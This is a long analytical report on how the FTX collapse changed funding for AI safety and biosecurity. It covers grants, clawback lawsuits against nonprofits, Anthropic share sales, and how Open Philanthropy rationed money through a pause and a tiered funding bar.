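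*Guarding Against Pandemics*, an Effective Altruism Forum post seeking donations for the group of that name, said that Bankman-Fried and others already funded the group's lobbying well. The group also had a political action committee, which gave money to candidates from both parties who would support biosecurity. US law limits how much each person can give to such a committee, so one billionaire could not fund it alone, and the group asked for many small and medium donations. The lobbying was therefore much more exposed to the loss of Bankman-Fried's money than the committee was.

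Guarding Against Pandemics also put over $500,000 towards a ballot measure in Denver. The measure would have added 1.5 percentage points to the city's marijuana sales tax to pay for pandemic research, according to InfluenceWatch's *Gabe Bankman-Fried*. The group bought a townhouse near the US Capitol for $3.3 million and held receptions there for members of Congress and their staff.

A separate committee, Protect Our Future, spent much larger sums on elections. NBC News' *Brothers behind Democrats' 'crypto PAC' say they're actually pandemic-focused* reports that Guarding Against Pandemics chose candidates it considered champions of pandemic prevention, and Protect Our Future, run by Democratic operatives, campaigned for some of the Democrats among them. Sam Bankman-Fried supplied $27 million of the committee's $28.5 million in 2022, according to The Star News Network's *FTX Founder Funded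 Phoenix-Based PAC That Helped Democrats in 2022* (2022).

Over a third of that money supported one congressional candidate, Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist whom Bankman-Fried had never met. *Protect Our Future's Crypto Politics* puts the spending on Flynn at $10 million. Election Law Blog, quoting Theodore Schleifer in Puck, puts it at about $12 million and adds that no outside group had ever spent so much on one House primary.

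It is unclear how much of this spending should count as biosecurity. Protect Our Future described its mission as preventing pandemics, but Bankman-Fried also wanted favourable rules for cryptocurrency and had testified to Congress about them. *Protect Our Future's Crypto Politics* questions the committee's stated purpose, though the committee repeatedly denied serving Bankman-Fried's business interests. Even if its purpose was sincere, most of the money went on campaigns that would have ended with the 2022 elections, so losing it did not close a laboratory or leave a researcher without a salary.

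### Life-science companies and journalism

Another large sum went to companies working on medicine and biology. In July 2023 FTX's bankruptcy administrators sued to recover about $71.5 million that FTX and Alameda had paid to the FTX Foundation and Latona, Bankman-Fried's life-science fund. The Block's *FTX administrators file to recover $71M from its philanthropic and life science arms* (2023) dates the investments from February to October 2022 and names Lumen Bioscience, GreenLight Biosciences, Genetic Networks and 4J Therapeutics among the companies. None of these four companies appears on the copy of the Future Fund's list, so most of this money was probably separate from the fund's awards.

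CoinDesk's *FTX Seeks to Recover $71M From Its Philanthropic and Life Science Arms* (2023) reported that the administrators' lawyers argued the payments served Bankman-Fried's "personal aggrandizement". The lawyers had a legal interest in saying so. Still, life science is much broader than biosecurity, and investing in a biotech company may do little to prepare for a pandemic.

ProPublica (2022) announced that Building a Stronger Future, the Bankman-Fried brothers' family foundation, would give it $5 million over three years to investigate the origins of Covid-19, biological threats and preparations for future pandemics. The newsroom had received only the first of three instalments when FTX collapsed.

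### How the balance depends on what counts

The Future Fund's $30 million, the life-science payments, Bankman-Fried's gifts to Protect Our Future and the ProPublica grant add up to about $134 million. This total leaves out the money for Guarding Against Pandemics and may count a few awards twice. The ratio of AI to biosecurity funding changes greatly depending on which payments are included.

| What counts | AI safety | Biosecurity | AI-to-biosecurity ratio |
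|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund awards by June 2022 | $20 million | $30 million | 0.7 to 1 |
| The same, without known investments in companies | $20 million | $13 million | 1.5 to 1 |
| Future Fund awards and the other biosecurity money | $20 million | $134 million | 0.15 to 1 |
| All of the above and Anthropic | $520 million | $134 million | 3.9 to 1 |

Grants to nonprofits are the most useful measure for judging how the collapse affected each field, because nonprofits were the most likely to need the same donor again. By that measure, FTX leaned somewhat towards AI, though less than Open Philanthropy did.

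In four months, the Future Fund awarded 30% as much to biosecurity, and 10% as much to AI, as Open Philanthropy had given to each field in total up to December 2021. Without the fund's investments in companies, the figures are about 13% and 10%, so its grants alone were almost as large a boost to AI as to biosecurity.

The Future Fund had quickly become important to AI safety. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, the year after the collapse. The fund had awarded about 70% of that amount in roughly half a year.

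## What grantees lost and who replaced it

The collapse of FTX could cost a single organisation money in several ways. Suppose a nonprofit had won a $1 million grant, had received $600,000 of it by November 2022 and expected a second $1 million grant. It would lose the unpaid $400,000 and the second grant. FTX's bankruptcy estate, which gathers what the failed company owned or can recover and shares it among the people FTX owed, might also demand the $600,000 back. That would leave the nonprofit $2 million short of its plans, and its connection to a famous fraud might put off other donors and politicians.

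### Money that never arrived

A grantee with a binding agreement could claim the unpaid part of its grant from FTX's estate as an unsecured creditor. In the first weeks nobody knew whether these creditors would get anything, and a small nonprofit could hardly pay salaries out of a claim that might take years to settle.

Grantees with long grants stood to lose the most money. ProPublica was still waiting for two of its three instalments, worth about $3.3 million if all three were equal. A researcher on a three-month grant stood to lose much less, but may have had no other income.

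Applicants had no claim to money they had only hoped to receive, even if they had hired staff expecting it. Regrantors still had most of their budgets left in June 2022. They had favoured AI over biorisk, so AI applicants probably lost more of this potential funding than biosecurity applicants did.

### How a clawback works

A clawback usually starts with a letter asking the recipient to return the money. The two sides may then agree on a sum. If they don't, the estate can file a complaint in the bankruptcy court, and a recipient who ignores it can lose by default. US law gives the estate two main grounds for such a claim.

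The first is a preference, which covers payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, a period that began in mid-August 2022 for FTX. The rule stops a failing company from paying its favourite creditors in full while the rest get almost nothing. Suppose a company has $2 million and owes $1 million to each of ten suppliers. If it pays one of them in full, the other nine get 11 cents on the dollar. Reversing the payment gives all ten 20 cents. The rule doesn't usually apply to grants, because a gift doesn't normally settle a debt. It might apply if the donor had already made a binding commitment to pay.

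The second ground, a fraudulent transfer, covers payments made up to two years before the bankruptcy under federal law, and sometimes earlier ones under state law. All of the Future Fund's awards fell within those two years. The recipient need not have done anything fraudulent. The estate can try to show either that the payer intended to "hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors, or that the payer was insolvent and received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. A large gift from an insolvent company is easy to challenge on the second test, because a donation brings the donor no asset that creditors could sell.

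A nonprofit may have to repay FTX money it has already spent, because the law makes it liable for the value of the payment. A recipient has a defence if it acted in good faith and gave value in return, but research that benefits the world does nothing for FTX's customers. The nonprofit's employees are much safer, since they gave their labour in exchange for their pay. If a nonprofit spent $200,000 of FTX money on two researchers, it may have to find another $200,000 while the researchers keep their salaries. A 1998 law protects some charitable gifts by individuals, but it does not cover gifts by companies or gifts that a donor made to defraud creditors.

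In February 2026, Chief Judge Karen Owens of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware applied these rules to a grantee in the *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*. The FTX Recovery Trust, which took over the estate's claims, sought $685,000 from Goodly Labs, a nonprofit focused on artificial intelligence. The FTX Foundation, later renamed FTX Philanthropy, had paid Goodly $500,000 in March 2022 and $185,000 that October.

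Goodly pointed out that FTX Philanthropy was not one of the bankrupt companies, which many grantees had hoped would protect them. Owens found that the trust had alleged enough facts to treat the charity as part of the bankrupt group. The trust alleged that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues controlled both, that most of the charity's money came from Alameda accounts that mixed in customers' deposits, and that each payment had passed through the charity to Goodly within a single day.

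Goodly also argued that the trust had not connected these grants to the fraud. Owens accepted that donations had made the founders look trustworthy, which helped to hide the fraud and attract outside investment. The founders hoped that growth would cover the shortfall in FTX's accounts.

Owens dismissed the trust's claim of unjust enrichment because the trust had not alleged that Goodly knew of the fraud, and such claims usually require some wrongdoing or mistake by the recipient. The fraudulent-transfer claims went ahead even without that allegation. Goodly could still defeat them, since a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The trust pursued both payments as fraudulent transfers, although the October payment fell within the 90-day period.

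### What the estate took back from nonprofits

FTX's new managers first asked recipients to return money voluntarily and warned that they would sue those who refused for repayment with interest, according to Coinlive's *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried's Charitable Donations*. The estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court by the time an independent examiner reported on the bankruptcy, according to *FTX examiner report*, a forum post about the findings.

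The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, two charities, one British and one American, that housed several of effective altruism's main organisations. These included the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers service 80,000 Hours, which send people into both AI safety and biosecurity. In late 2023 the two charities paid the estate $26,786,503, all the money they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. They announced the settlement in *EV updates*. If the examiner's $70 million includes this payment, Effective Ventures paid more than a third of it.

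Some of the repayment came from other donors rather than leftover FTX money. These donors had knowingly allowed Effective Ventures to use some of their gifts for the settlement, so that money went to FTX's creditors and the projects received nothing new for it. Mintz, a law firm that Effective Ventures hired, found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. The charities then decided to turn their projects into independent organisations, partly because the events of 2022 had made the drawbacks of centralisation more obvious.

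The settlement also helped people who had received FTX money through Effective Ventures. According to court papers discussed in *habryka's quick takes*, a forum thread, suing many of the smaller recipients would have cost more than it was worth. The estate's lawyers reached a similar conclusion about the smallest direct donations. Many people who had received less than $50,000 had still been sent letters demanding repayment, and faced months of uncertainty before they could safely spend what was left. AI safety had more of these small recipients, but the sums at stake were low.

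The estate had two years to sue. Just before the deadline in November 2024, it filed complaints against 26 nonprofits that had refused to return donations, as CryptoRank reported. The claims ranged from $75,000 to $10 million and totaled $55.3 million. Most of the defendants were political groups, both Democratic and Republican.

After the deadline, most remaining grantees were safe from lawsuits by the FTX estate. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, a forum post, listed two exceptions: recipients the estate had already sued and those who had signed an agreement to extend the time limit. Foreign recipients might also face longer limits under their own laws. One grantee in New Zealand planned to wait out that country's six-year limit. Another grantee, whose grant had been too small for the estate to pursue, gave the full amount to global health and poverty charities.

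### Emergency money

Within days of the collapse, Open Philanthropy offered to consider FTX grantees in its own fields alongside its other applicants. It also kept its existing commitments and set out to prevent harmful disruption at the groups it considered most important. One of its teams, advised by former Future Fund staff, looked for other donors who might give more than $250,000 to projects that had lost FTX funding. Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, ran a parallel effort.

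None of these efforts seems to have published its totals by field, and their design could have favoured either AI safety or biosecurity. AI awards were smaller and more numerous, so an effort with plenty of money but few staff would have found it easier to help biosecurity grantees. An effort with little money but many willing assessors could have saved more projects in AI.

Open Philanthropy refused when the AI safety group Lightcone Infrastructure asked for money to return to FTX's creditors. A grant would have protected a useful organisation, but the cash would have gone to the bankruptcy estate. This made money lost to clawbacks harder to replace than unpaid grants, because a donor who covers an unpaid grant gets the research it was meant to buy.

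### Three AI organisations

Lightcone runs LessWrong, a website where much AI safety discussion takes place, and had also run offices for researchers. By its own account, it received about $4 million in FTX grants and had spent nearly all of it by the time FTX collapsed. It ran out of money in early 2023 and stayed in debt until around the third quarter of that year.

In May 2024 the estate sued a nonprofit in Berkeley for about $5 million in donations (Lever, 2024, *FTX Wants Calif. Org To Return $5M In Donations*). The defendants include Lightcone and its legal sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality (PacerMonitor, 2024, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*). Lightcone said it had offered a large part of its remaining cash and assets to settle, and that the estate had rejected the offer without making a counter-offer.

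Open Philanthropy replaced some of Lightcone's income. *Lightcone Infrastructure general support* records a recommendation of $2.96 million over two years. Most of this was for LessWrong and new projects, but $370,000 was an "exit grant", which signalled that Open Philanthropy would stop funding Lightcone's other work. Good Ventures later refused any more recommendations to fund Lightcone. According to Lightcone's account in Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, that left the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the only one of its three largest funders still supporting it. Pollock guesses that the FTX scandal had made Moskovitz more worried about his reputation. If so, Lightcone lost two funders because of FTX. But Good Ventures may have had other reasons, and Open Philanthropy had continued to support Lightcone after the collapse.

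Lightcone was still operating at the end of 2025, but it needed about $2 million to keep its programmes going through 2026 and expected to close if it raised less than $1.4 million.

The Center for AI Safety had received more from FTX than Lightcone had. FTX paid it at least $6.5 million between May and September 2022, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the estate asked the court for permission to demand the center's records. The estate complained that the center had not voluntarily accounted for the money after a phone call in August 2023 and emails in October.

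This was a request for information, and it is unclear whether the centre repaid anything. The collapse did not stop its work. Its 2023 statement on extinction risk gave it a public success to show donors as interest in AI was rising, an advantage few biosecurity groups had that year.

The third organisation, Goodly Labs, received $685,000, much less than the other two, but was still defending itself in court more than three years after FTX's last payment. Together, the three organisations received about $12 million from FTX that the estate later investigated or tried to recover. Similar cases in biosecurity mostly involved companies and political groups.

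### Biosecurity organisations that found new money

The Future Fund awarded $1.2 million to SecureBio, which works on detecting and preventing engineered pandemics. A list of Open Philanthropy grants includes three to SecureBio worth $8 million in total, including $4 million for general support and $3.43 million for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that searches genetic material in samples such as sewage for signs of new pathogens. The titles in the list include years from 2023 to 2025, so these grants probably came after the collapse.

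The Council on Strategic Risks had received $400,000 from the Future Fund for its work on biological threats. Open Philanthropy's list of grants shows two to the council, worth about $6.7 million in all, for fellowships, policy work and general costs. Both organisations therefore received far more from Open Philanthropy than from FTX. They did not have to shrink to their 2022 budgets, and the loss of the Future Fund did not leave all of biosecurity without support.

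But these two were among the easiest biosecurity groups to rescue because they had professional staff, a track record and goals that matched Open Philanthropy's plans. An unusual project that a regrantor had just discovered would have had a harder time finding a new funder.

The new money also supported a different mix of work, replacing funding for research and policy groups more than funding for vaccine companies. The Future Fund had put over half of its early biorisk money into companies, mainly those developing vaccines and diagnostics. Of the 24 biosecurity grants in Open Philanthropy's list, totaling $32 million, the only substantial ones to drug companies were $2.3 million to Exscientia and $1 million to Eradivir. The five largest grants, to SecureBio and three policy groups, made up nearly three-quarters of the total.

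### Shares in Anthropic and the biotech companies

Anthropic kept the $500 million it had raised from FTX and didn't need a replacement funder, because it had sold shares for the money. FTX's estate took over the shares. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) puts Anthropic's value at the time of the investment at $3.4 billion. In February 2024, Axios calculated that the stake might fetch well over $2 billion.

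The estate got less than that, about $1.35 billion from two sales, or 2.7 times what FTX had paid. It sold most of its shares for about $900 million and the remaining 15 million about two months later for $452 million, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale*. Buyers paid $30 a share in both sales. G Squared, a venture capital fund, was the largest buyer in the second sale, taking nearly a third of the shares.

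The profit of about $850 million was more than five times the value of all the Future Fund's awards up to September 2022. The estate used it to help repay FTX's customers and other creditors, and none of it went to AI safety or biosecurity. The founders had misused the customers' and creditors' money for investments as well as donations.

The life-science companies, like Anthropic, had received investments. A company that gives an investor shares can argue that the investor received fair value. The estate had no reason to dispute this with Anthropic, because the shares had risen. But in its July 2023 suit, it treated the life-science payments as bad investments and tried to recover the cash.

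*TOGETHER Files 2 extra*, a post on a blog critical of one of the companies, breaks down the roughly $71 million in dispute. Five smaller companies had received a total of $17.75 million. They reached a tentative deal under which Bankman-Fried's life-science charity, Latona, would give the estate its shares, a loan convertible into shares and its rights to future royalties, and the estate would then drop its other claims. If the deal went through, these companies kept their capital, much as Anthropic had.

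The remaining $53.25 million had gone to Platform Life Sciences, a Canadian company that runs the TOGETHER trial of treatments for Covid-19. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its dealings with FTX had taken place outside the United States. In December 2023 the judge refused for the time being (Dorsey 2023, *Alameda Research Ltd. & FTX Trading Ltd. v. Platform Life Sciences Inc.*). The judge found that the estate had shown enough links to the United States to justify further investigation, and that the company's witness was unconvincing. The ruling did not decide whether the company owed the money.

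Even if Platform Life Sciences won, it could easily struggle to attract new investors, because raising more money would turn Latona's investment into almost 54% of the company's shares. Six of the twelve senior people listed on its website over the previous year had also left by late 2023, though not necessarily because of FTX. The TOGETHER trial tested existing drugs against Covid-19, so its difficulties were a loss to medicine more than to work on engineered pandemics.

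### The cost to pandemic politics

Bankman-Fried's political donations may have damaged biosecurity more than the lost grants did. According to Fortune (2023), he had given at least $40 million to politics in two years, mostly to Democrats, and claimed to have secretly given as much to Republicans. One in three members of Congress had received money from FTX executives. After the collapse, many politicians tried to distance themselves from the company, and some gave its donations to charity.

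Guarding Against Pandemics, the lobbying group run by Gabe Bankman-Fried, was badly placed to survive FTX's collapse. It had lost its main funder, and its leader shared a surname with the man accused of the fraud. It also relied on friendly relations with members of both parties, who now had reason to avoid anyone connected to FTX. It is unclear how long the group lasted, but its campaign could not continue on the same scale without Sam Bankman-Fried's money.

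Charitable grants could not fully replace this campaign, since US charities may not pay for election campaigning and face limits on lobbying. Pandemic policy did find other supporters, including Open Philanthropy, which gave $4.6 million in 2025 to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former officials who advise on biological threats. Such a group can publish proposals and brief officials, but it cannot spend $10 million to help elect an ally to Congress.

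AI safety's political standing depended much less on FTX than biosecurity's did. Protect Our Future, Bankman-Fried's main election committee, had presented itself as a campaign against pandemics, so voters and politicians had little reason to connect its spending with AI. Within a year of the collapse, AI advocates had helped bring about an international summit and a presidential order. ChatGPT's success probably contributed more to this than AI safety's weaker link to FTX. Still, AI advocates were finding new allies in Washington while biosecurity advocates there were trying to recover from a scandal.

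The political damage is the best evidence that the collapse hurt biosecurity more, but nobody has measured it. Pandemic advocates might have struggled in 2023 even with Bankman-Fried's money, because Congress was already losing interest in Covid-19 and Carrick Flynn had lost the primary in Oregon months before FTX failed.

### What a fair comparison would need

The known cases are not a random sample. Lawsuits draw attention to organisations that had large sums to return or refused to settle, and Open Philanthropy's list includes only projects it chose to fund. Neither source covers projects that closed quietly in early 2023.

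A fair comparison would track every FTX award in both fields. For each one, it would record how much FTX promised, how much it had paid by November 2022, how much the recipient later returned and how much new money the recipient received within a year or two. The net loss would be the amount promised but not paid plus the amount returned, minus any new money given because of the collapse.

It is hardest to estimate how much of the later funding replaced FTX money. For example, if Open Philanthropy would have given SecureBio $5 million of its $8 million even if FTX had survived, only the other $3 million would count as a replacement. Open Philanthropy was expanding over these years, so counting the full amount would make the recovery look much better than it was. Comparing FTX grantees with similar groups that had never taken FTX money would help separate the effects of the collapse from those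 of the market fall and of growing interest in AI.

Researchers would also have to compare projects of similar quality. If an excellent AI project survived and a weak biosecurity project closed, the reason might be their quality rather than their fields. The Future Fund's assessments would be a useful starting point, since its staff judged both kinds of project before anyone knew the money would run out.

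Most of the records needed to trace what grantees lost and who replaced it are private or scattered. The surviving list of the Future Fund's awards is incomplete and doesn't show which payments arrived. The estate has reported its recoveries from nonprofits as a single total, not by field. The most useful missing records are probably the applications that other funders rejected in the months after the collapse, because they would show which FTX grantees looked for new money and failed to find it.

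## How Open Philanthropy rationed money after the collapse

In November 2022, as FTX's former grantees were looking for new money, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community growth. It was the largest funder in both AI safety and biosecurity. Karnofsky expected the pause to last about a month. Grants for global health continued as before.

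During the pause, staff could still make a grant if it was urgent and seemed very likely to meet whatever standard came next, especially if it was small. Open Philanthropy also helped some of FTX's grantees and kept its calls for applications open, although staff put off assessing most applications. On 30 January, Karnofsky (2023) announced in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* that the pause had ended about a month earlier, after around seven weeks. A pause of that length could hurt an organisation with salaries to pay, but it was too short to change the balance between AI safety and biosecurity for long. The stricter rules that followed were more likely to have a lasting effect.

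### Why money was short

Karnofsky raised the funding bar partly because FTX had exited and Open Philanthropy's own assets had fallen. He also did so because more people were working on long-run risks and Open Philanthropy was spending more on them.

The assets had lost about 40% of their value by July 2022, well before FTX collapsed, according to Berger and Favaloro (2022), *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*. By the end of the year the loss was almost half, according to Berger (2023), *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. Much of it came from the falling price of Meta shares, which Moskovitz has gradually been selling. Berger reported that by March 2024 the assets had regained about half of what they had lost and were about 25% below their level at the end of 2021.

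FTX had concentrated on long-run risks, so Open Philanthropy's cuts in global health give some idea of the effect the market fall could have had on its own. Open Philanthropy reduced its planned 2022 donation to GiveWell's charities from $500 million to $350 million. Mainly because of its losses, it also roughly doubled the good per dollar it required of global health grants. The market fall could therefore have forced a higher bar in AI safety and biosecurity even if FTX had survived. But Open Philanthropy had known about most of its losses since July and had still expanded its longtermist grantmaking that year. It paused only when FTX failed, so FTX's failure explains the timing of the pause better than the market fall does.

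The growing pool of applicants would eventually have strained a fixed budget. Berger later estimated that the set of longtermist projects worth funding had been growing by around 50% a year. At that rate it more than doubles in two years, so a budget that once covered all of it would cover less than half.

Open Philanthropy had little practice at turning down good longtermist projects for lack of money, because before the collapse a shortage of such projects had limited its longtermist spending more than its budget had.

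### Ranking the old grants

To set a new bar, Open Philanthropy reviewed nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funders had made. Each team lead ranked their own team's grants, using rough estimates of impact and the grantmakers' intuitions. Karnofsky then merged the lists, mostly deferring to the leads. If the first $1 million of a grant seemed much more valuable than the next $1 million, the two parts could be ranked separately.

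The instructions were vague about what made one grant better than another. The basic test was which of the two Open Philanthropy would make if it could make only one. If a $10 million grant does 9 units of good per dollar and a $100,000 grant does 10, someone who could make only one would choose the larger, but someone trying to do the most good with a fixed budget would start with the smaller. Karnofsky came to prefer good per dollar as the measure, and suspected that most rankers had used it anyway.

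Haydn Belfield, who commented on the announcement, tried to reconstruct the list from Open Philanthropy's public database. He found 142 longtermist grants made since the start of July 2021, worth about $235 million. The smallest was $2,400, and the ten largest made up more than half of the total.

| Field | Grants in the top ten | Total | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 5 | $86.8 million | $38.9 million to the think tank CSET |
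| Biosecurity | 3 | $26.4 million | $11.1 million for a Californian ballot initiative on pandemics |
| Effective altruism community | 2 | $16.0 million | $8.9 million for a coworking space in Harvard Square |

Among these ten grants, AI safety received 3.3 times as much as biosecurity. Without the CSET grant, the ratio would have been 1.8. Where a single large grant ranked could therefore noticeably change each field's share of the money.

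### How much Open Philanthropy could spend each year

To work out a sustainable budget, Karnofsky's team then asked how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if it meant to use up its longtermist capital over 20 to 50 years.

Suppose a funder has capital *K*, earns a real return *r* (the return after inflation) and wants to spend the same amount *s* at the end of each year for *n* years. To make a payment in *t* years' time, it needs to set aside *s*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today, because the money grows in the meantime. These sums must add up to *K*:

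*K* = *s*/(1 + *r*) + *s*/(1 + *r*)² + … + *s*/(1 + *r*)^*n* = *s* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)/*r*

The share of the original capital that the funder can spend each year is therefore:

*s*/*K* = *r*/(1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

At a 5% return, this comes to 0.05/(1 − 1.05^−20), or about 8%, over 20 years and about 5.5% over 50 years. A funder that spends 5% or less a year never runs out of money.

The budget also depends on how much of the capital is for longtermist work. Karnofsky assumed 30% to 50%, which he considered conservative. About 30% of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking so far had gone to longtermist work. The table shows what these assumptions would mean for a hypothetical funder with $10 billion.

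| Time to spend the capital | Share spent each year | Longtermist budget at 30% of capital | Longtermist budget at 50% of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 8.0% | $241 million | $401 million |
| 50 years | 5.5% | $164 million | $274 million |
| Never | 5.0% | $150 million | $250 million |

Planning to spend over 20 years instead of 50 raises the annual longtermist budget by 46%, while raising the longtermist share from 30% to 50% increases it by 67%. The split between longtermism and global health therefore affected the budget more than the timetable did, and Open Philanthropy was still reviewing that split when it set its funding bar.

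### Where the bar fell

Karnofsky's team divided the merged ranking into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1. It calculated what Open Philanthropy would have spent if it had funded only tiers 1 and 2, then tiers 1 to 3, and so on. The team decided to fund everything in tiers 1 to 4. Tier 5 grants could also receive money if they were quick to investigate and staff recognised that Open Philanthropy might later stop funding work of that quality. Karnofsky called the exercise "very messy" and acknowledged that the choice relied heavily on intuition.

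About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had given to longtermist work over the 18 months would have cleared the firm bar at tier 4, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% would have received funding under the new rules. Applied to Belfield's total, these shares mean that about $94 million would have cleared tier 4, about $70 million more would have reached only tier 5, where funding depended on the conditions, and about $70 million would have fallen below both bars.

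One grant that failed the new test was for Wytham Abbey, a country house near Oxford that Effective Ventures bought as a venue for conferences and workshops. Berger explained that Open Philanthropy had agreed to the purchase when FTX's huge commitments made money seem plentiful, which lowered its bar. Some of the tightening after November 2022 therefore reversed an earlier loosening that FTX had helped cause. Open Philanthropy later asked Effective Ventures to sell the building.

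Despite the higher bar, Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's longtermist funding to stay level or rise, because so many good projects now had no other funder. He also expected to end support for more grantees than usual, but to give them time to plan.

It is unclear how much better a grant now had to be to get funded. Benjamin Todd asked whether the weakest grants Open Philanthropy would still make were now two or three times as valuable as before, and Karnofsky had no good answer. His team had ranked the grants partly because he did not trust any estimate of how much good they did per dollar enough to act on it.

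The new bar was stricter than the available money required. Spending under the new policy could roughly double and still take about 20 years to use up the capital. This implied spending about 4% of the capital a year, less than the assumed return of 5%, so the capital would grow. A longtermist fund of $5 billion, for example, would earn $250 million in its first year and spend about $200 million. By contrast, Berger and Favaloro had suggested that the global health side spend roughly 8–10% of its remaining assets each year. Karnofsky wanted room to increase longtermist spending because he expected good projects to multiply faster than the capital over the next few years, so applicants in AI safety and biosecurity were competing partly with future projects.

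Some commenters thought this far too patient for AI. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea suggested planning for the possibility that the AI money would be most useful within five or ten years. At a 5% return, Open Philanthropy could then have spent about 23% of its AI capital each year over five years, or 13% over ten, instead of 8%. Karnofsky replied in March 2023 that a funder might want extra money just before transformative AI arrived, when it would be clearer what to do. He added that even a 10–25% chance of AI taking longer was some reason to hold money back. He had also looked over the ranking and did not think the projects below the bar were good enough to justify spending faster.

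This exchange is some evidence that arguments about AI did not immediately shift the balance of funding toward AI safety. A few months after ChatGPT came out, Open Philanthropy declined to adopt a shorter spending timetable for AI alone, which would have given AI a larger annual budget than biosecurity.

Open Philanthropy's sense of scarcity eventually passed. The forum post *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* recounts that in 2026 the funder, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, added $825 million to its planned support for GiveWell's charities because it expected more money from Good Ventures and other donors.

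### How one bar could cut two fields unequally

The pause and the new bar applied equally to AI safety and biosecurity, but Open Philanthropy did not publish how much of each field's past funding fell below the bar.

A rise in the bar hurts a field more if many of its projects were just above the old bar, as Berger and Favaloro illustrated with hypothetical numbers from global health. They measured the good a dollar does relative to giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The first $10 million for a bednet charity might do 1,100 times as much good, and the next $10 million 1,000 times as much, because the charity can hand out more nets in another region. For a group researching malaria treatments, the figures might be 2,000 and then only 500, because few suitable scientists would be left to hire. With a bar of 950, the bednet charity gets $20 million and the researchers get $10 million.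 If the bar rises to 1,050, the charity loses half its money and the researchers lose nothing.

Suppose Open Philanthropy had given $100 million to AI safety and $50 million to biosecurity, and $90 million of the total passed the new bar. These numbers are invented, but the overall 60% pass rate is within Karnofsky's range.

| Where most of the weaker grants were | AI money above the bar | Biosecurity money above the bar | AI-to-biosecurity ratio |
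|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | $60 million | $30 million | 2 to 1 |
| In biosecurity | $75 million | $15 million | 5 to 1 |
| In AI safety | $50 million | $40 million | 1.25 to 1 |

The published percentages are therefore consistent with a large shift towards AI, a shift towards biosecurity or no change. The final balance would also depend on who received the $60 million that the higher bar had freed. In the second case, biosecurity would need $35 million of that money to return to its original $50 million.

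It is hard to guess which case was closest to the truth. Some biosecurity work, such as buying protective equipment, can absorb money much as bednets do, but none of the three largest biosecurity grants on Belfield's list was mainly for that kind of work. One of them was $5.3 million for a coworking space. If Open Philanthropy judged that grant as harshly as Wytham Abbey, biosecurity would have lost a fifth of the money in its three largest grants. If the CSET grant fell below the bar instead, AI safety would have lost 45% of the money in its five largest.

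Much also depended on how Karnofsky merged the lists. A biosecurity lead could rank the biosecurity grants, but Karnofsky had to decide whether the tenth-best of them was worth more than the twentieth-best AI grant. If he thought AI was the greater danger, he had reason to place AI grants higher throughout the merged list. His leave of absence to work on AI began five weeks after he announced the new bar. One person's view of the two risks could therefore have affected hundreds of millions of dollars in later grants, though this doesn't show that he ranked biosecurity grants unfairly.

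### The argument over publishing the tiers

Open Philanthropy could not easily explain its new funding bar to outsiders. Staff were to fund a project if it seemed at least as good as the weakest grants in tier 4, and only people who knew those grants could make the comparison.

In the comments on Karnofsky's announcement, the user weeatquince asked Open Philanthropy to publish the full list so that founders could design projects it was likely to support, other donors could fund good work it had missed, and critics could point out its mistakes. The user compared Open Philanthropy with GiveWell, which is much more open about its standards. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, found it harder to tell what funders wanted in biosecurity than in global health. This uncertainty made it more hesitant to start organisations that would need Open Philanthropy's longtermist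 money. If others were also hesitant, Open Philanthropy's secrecy about its funding bar may have slowed the growth of the biosecurity field.

Another user, Aleks_K, feared that a public list would divide the movement into first-class and second-class organisations. Readers would treat a tier as a judgement of the whole organisation, though it applied to only one grant. They would also lack much of the information behind the ranking, and organisations would want explanations of their tiers. A third commenter, Jason, pointed out that staff had compiled the list quickly for internal use, and suggested treating each tier as accurate only to within one level.

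Several people proposed compromises. Weeatquince suggested removing names and exact amounts. Jonas Vollmer proposed letting grantees choose whether to reveal their tiers, and offered to reveal the tier of his own programme, the Atlas Fellowship. Peter Wildeford of Rethink Priorities and Habryka of Lightcone also offered to reveal theirs. Belfield thought consulting 100 or more grantees would take too much senior staff time and might damage relationships, and suggested releasing the list of grants without the tiers. A few days later Vollmer withdrew his proposal because he expected people to misread the results, and Habryka said he was unsure whether publication would be good overall.

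Others asked Open Philanthropy to at least tell each grantee its tier privately. As far as Wildeford knew, it had not done so. Karnofsky returned to the thread in March to answer other questions but did not respond to the requests about tiers.

Most of the objections were about effects on individual organisations. They would hardly apply to a short table showing how much AI and biosecurity funding had passed the bar, with the FTX grants listed separately, because it would name no grantees. The table would also show which field the new bar had cut more.

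## When spending on the two fields diverged

If the FTX collapse shifted the balance of spending towards AI safety, the ratio of AI safety to biosecurity spending should have jumped in late 2022 or 2023 and then stayed high. The surviving records show no clear jump. Open Philanthropy's known AI grants fell in 2023, and ratios above 5 to 1 appear only in figures that begin in 2024 and seem to count AI safety more broadly than the earlier ones. No published series seems to count both fields in the same way from 2015 to 2026, so a yearly record has to combine several sources.

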